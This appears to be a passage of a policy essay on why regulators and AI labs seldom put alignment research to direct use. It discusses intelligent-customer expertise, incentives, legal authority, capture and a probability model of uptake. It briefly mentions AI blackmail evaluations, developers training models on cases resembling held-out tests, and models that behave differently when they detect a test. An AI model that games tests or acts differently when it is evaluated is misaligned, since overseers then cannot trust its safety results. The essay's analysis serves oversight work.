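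Regulators may benefit most from an AI assistant's explanations. An official could give the assistant a report of a 0% blackmail rate and ask what might be wrong with the evidence, and a good assistant would probably suggest that the developer had trained the model on cases similar to those in the test. The official would need to be suspicious enough to ask, but that takes far less knowledge than finding the problem unaided.

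The assistant may come from the company whose report it is reading, or from a rival, and it may miss things, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it reviewed transcripts for the British institute. According to sources cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run their experiments but still decide for themselves which results to trust. If the people who know these models best still make that decision, a ministry should be slow to delegate it. This could change quickly, though, and an argument for hiring that rests on what agents cannot do may stop being true before the new employees' contracts end.

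### The intelligent customer rule

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the operator of a nuclear site to know enough to be an "intelligent customer" for any safety work it commissions. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as being able to see when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result.

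A plant operator may pay a contractor to prepare a safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. The operator's staff must be able to check that the contractor is qualified, uses a suitable method and has the right data and assumptions. They must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it, but they do not need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves.

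A government probably can't buy all the expertise it needs, but not all of it has to be in-house. A regulator could hire a contractor to write a held-out blackmail test if its own staff could specify what "held out" means, recognize when test cases resembled the training data, and reject the work if they did.

Some details carry over well to AI. ONR says an operator should always treat the company that designed the plant as an outside resource, however much that company knows. By the same reasoning, a developer's engineers can explain a safety report to a regulator, but their knowledge does not count as the regulator's. Contractors can count as in-house expertise if they work inside the organization and follow its procedures, much as Reich did on loan from Stanford. The operator also needs a plan for replacing people, especially where only one person can do a job. *Intelligent customer capability*,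 from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, makes a similar point about staff turnover and the loss of "corporate memory". After its recent turnover, the American centre would have trouble meeting that standard.

ONR supports the rule by saying that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to a number of accidents and near misses, including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. This is a regulator's reading of past accidents, and it does not measure how much safer intelligent customers are.

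The rule applies to companies that run nuclear sites, and it fits AI regulators imperfectly. Nuclear engineers have fairly settled methods, so a customer can ask whether a contractor followed a recognized one, but alignment researchers often disagree about which method is appropriate. Cohen and Levinthal thought that understanding research takes much the same abilities as doing it. If that is true of alignment, an intelligent customer would need to be nearly as expert as the contractor, and might lose the skill after a few years without running experiments.

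A regulator probably still needs significantly less expertise to judge technical work than to do it, because its staff can ask whether a test was held out without knowing how to fine-tune a model. A lab that changes its own training has to do more than judge someone else's work. In-house expertise therefore does limit direct use, but less than the premise suggests. An organization needs enough of its own specialists to specify and judge the work, and it can buy or automate much of the rest.

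### Other explanations for low use

A government or lab with the in-house expertise to understand a finding may still not use it. There are at least six possible reasons besides lack of expertise, and each implies a different prediction about when use would increase. Comparing these explanations without circular reasoning requires measuring expertise separately from use.

If commercial incentives were the limit, well-staffed labs would adopt findings that cost little or improve their products and ignore those that delay a release, even if their staff understood both equally well. Labs would also use more findings after a public failure, even with the same staff. This happened at OpenAI, which changed its release tests within days of withdrawing its sycophantic update. Anthropic's use of inoculation prompting is less informative because the method was both cheap and well understood.

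The White House official who spoke to Curi said that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to hold them back. They do have the ability, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Hiring more alignment specialists would not remove that risk.

If the main limit were missing legal authority, specialists would write sound recommendations that companies were free to ignore, and use would rise once a law took effect, without any new hiring. The European Union provides a test, though it is too early to know the result. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, while its technical staff was still small. If authority had been the main limit, the Commission should soon start basing requirements for developers on particular findings. If expertise is the limit, it will send out requests and accept most of the answers.

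Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the American accord creates no legally binding rules. Still, Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government. This is strong evidence that Washington can act forcefully, but weaker evidence that it can act on alignment findings, because most of them call for something more precise than a shutdown, such as a new test or a change in the training data.

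If lack of access to models limits direct use, use should fall when access stops and recover when it returns, even if the staff stay the same. The 17 days in which the British institute could not test the newest models fit this prediction, but that period was too short to show much about its use of research.

On 5 May 2026, the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release, sometimes with reduced safeguards or none (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). If lack of access had been the only obstacle, direct use should have increased afterwards, but outsiders cannot check because the centre stopped publishing its research that summer. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, evaluators who get into a company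 still need a way to make their results useful.

If political will were the limit, a government with experts, powers and access would still make little use of research, and that use would change when its leaders or their priorities changed. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asked for one month of access to advanced models before release, whereas an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents the change as a concession to business. Officials' ability to test models is unlikely to have changed between the two drafts. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

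Political will also affects how much expertise a government has. A government that does not want to regulate has little reason to hire people with the expertise to do so, so a small staff may result from low interest. In that case, extra specialists would have little influence unless they changed their leaders' minds.

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Its staff would use findings that suited companies and neglect those that did not, even when both were equally easy to understand. Von Knebel distinguishes capture through money and jobs, capture through shared identity and personal loyalty, and capture through information, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with complex material or show it only the evidence that helps them.

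More in-house expertise should reduce capture through information, because staff could check what companies told them. But hiring from labs may increase the other kinds of capture. The evidence is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which gives regulators a reason to be competent. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office.

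The explanation that the findings are not ready to use makes the clearest prediction, that even the best-staffed organizations would not use them. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that no evaluation existed for many kinds of risk, and that nobody had a way to verify whether someone was training a large model. Hiring more people to enforce a rule does not help much if no method can detect a violation. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain about the state of the field. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another.

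Anthropic used inoculation prompting in production, so some findings are clearly ready for use. The British institute's directors warned in their letter to the Prime Minister that others are not. A regulator that declines to require an unproven method may therefore be showing good judgement.

The main limit on direct use varies by organization. It is most likely to be in-house expertise in the European Union, which has legal powers but a small staff, and at labs with strong engineers but few people who study alignment. In Britain, authority and access seem to matter more, because the institute already has the specialists. In the United States, the main limit is probably political will, although the American centre is also short of money and people. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the limit is more often incentives, internal procedures or the state of the research.

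### How the limits combine

Several limits usually apply at once. In an invented example, a regulator has a 0.8 chance of obtaining a relevant finding, a 0.3 chance of understanding it, a 0.5 chance of adapting it to its work and a 0.5 chance of acting on it, where each chance assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The probability of direct use is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06. If new specialists double the chance of understanding to 0.6, the probability of direct use doubles to 0.12.

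Suppose an otherwise identical institute has no legal authority, so its chance of acting is only 0.05.

| | Obtain | Understand | Adapt | Act | Direct use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Regulator with more specialists | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Institute without authority | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Institute with more specialists | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

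The specialists double the rate of use in both places, but that means 60 more findings used out of 1,000 at the regulator and only six more at the institute. If the institute got the regulator's powers without hiring anyone, its rate would rise tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06.

The stage with the lowest probability isn't always the best one to improve, because improving it may take more time or money. A law might take ten years to pass, while a government could hire five specialists within a year. The possible gain from improving a stage also depends on how well it already works. The regulator already obtains 80% of findings, so perfect access to the literature would raise its use of findings by only a quarter.

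Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is the chance that a finding passes a stage after passing the one before. The calculation also assumes, more doubtfully, that improving one stage leaves the others unchanged. New specialists would probably also help with adaptation. If they raised the chance of adaptation from 0.5 to 0.7, the regulator's rate would reach 0.168. But the findings that only specialists can understand may also be the hardest to adapt. If the average chance of adaptation fell to 0.4, the rate would be 0.096. Specialists might also persuade legislators to grant new powers, which would raise the chance of acting.

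The example also shows that an organization "cannot" use research only if some stage has a probability of zero. Thin staffing usually lowers the chance of use without ruling it out, and substitutes such as contractors and AI assistants make a probability of zero less common.

### What follows for choosing research

A funder or researcher who wants findings used has at least three strategies besides paying for specialists.

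One option is for researchers to aim their work at users who can act on it, who at present are mostly the frontier labs. The European Commission may become another such user if its staff can use its new powers. A researcher could ask a lab which problems it would change its training to solve, and run the experiments on models similar to the lab's.

Capable users may need outside research least, which is a reason not to focus on them. Suppose a leading lab has a 50% chance of using a new method, but in four cases out of five would have developed an equivalent without help. The research makes a difference only 10% of the time. A weaker lab that has a 12% chance of using the method, and would never have developed it alone, benefits slightly more. Working mainly for leading labs also lets them decide which problems get attention, and they may prefer those that help their products.

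Researchers can also **make results easier to apply** by releasing code, data and weights, writing down the details they usually leave out, and adding a page of questions for a regulator to ask. *RECLAIM* suggests that this matters more as AI agents do more of the work, but its results may overstate the benefit because papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

This work takes time that researchers could spend on new results, and some of it will be out of date within months. For tests, a more serious objection is that packaging them so an institute can run them easily also makes them easy for a developer to train on. Researchers could publish the method and give the test cases only to evaluators, but then someone has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Easy tools may also give inexperienced users false confidence. A regulator who runs a blackmail test with one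 command and gets a score of 0% may be more confident that the model is safe than a regulator who has no test.

The remaining strategy is to **rely on conceptual use**, which needs neither legal authority nor much technical skill in the reader. In the invented example, the institute without authority acts on 0.6% of findings but understands 24% of them (0.8 × 0.3), and any of those could change how its staff see a problem. The British institute's letter to the Prime Minister shows that such an understanding can reach a head of government. A researcher with this aim could sensibly study basic questions, such as whether models behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and explain the answers to advisers who brief ministers.

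It is hard to tell whether this strategy works. If a finding doesn't have to lead to a decision, a funder can always claim that the research influenced the debate, and no one could disprove it. A leader may also learn that AI is dangerous without learning what to do about it, and respond with a measure that has little to do with the evidence. Funders can guard against the first problem by naming in advance whose view a project should change and how they would find out. For example, they might ask a regulator's staff, before and after a briefing, what they would conclude from a reported blackmail rate of 0%.
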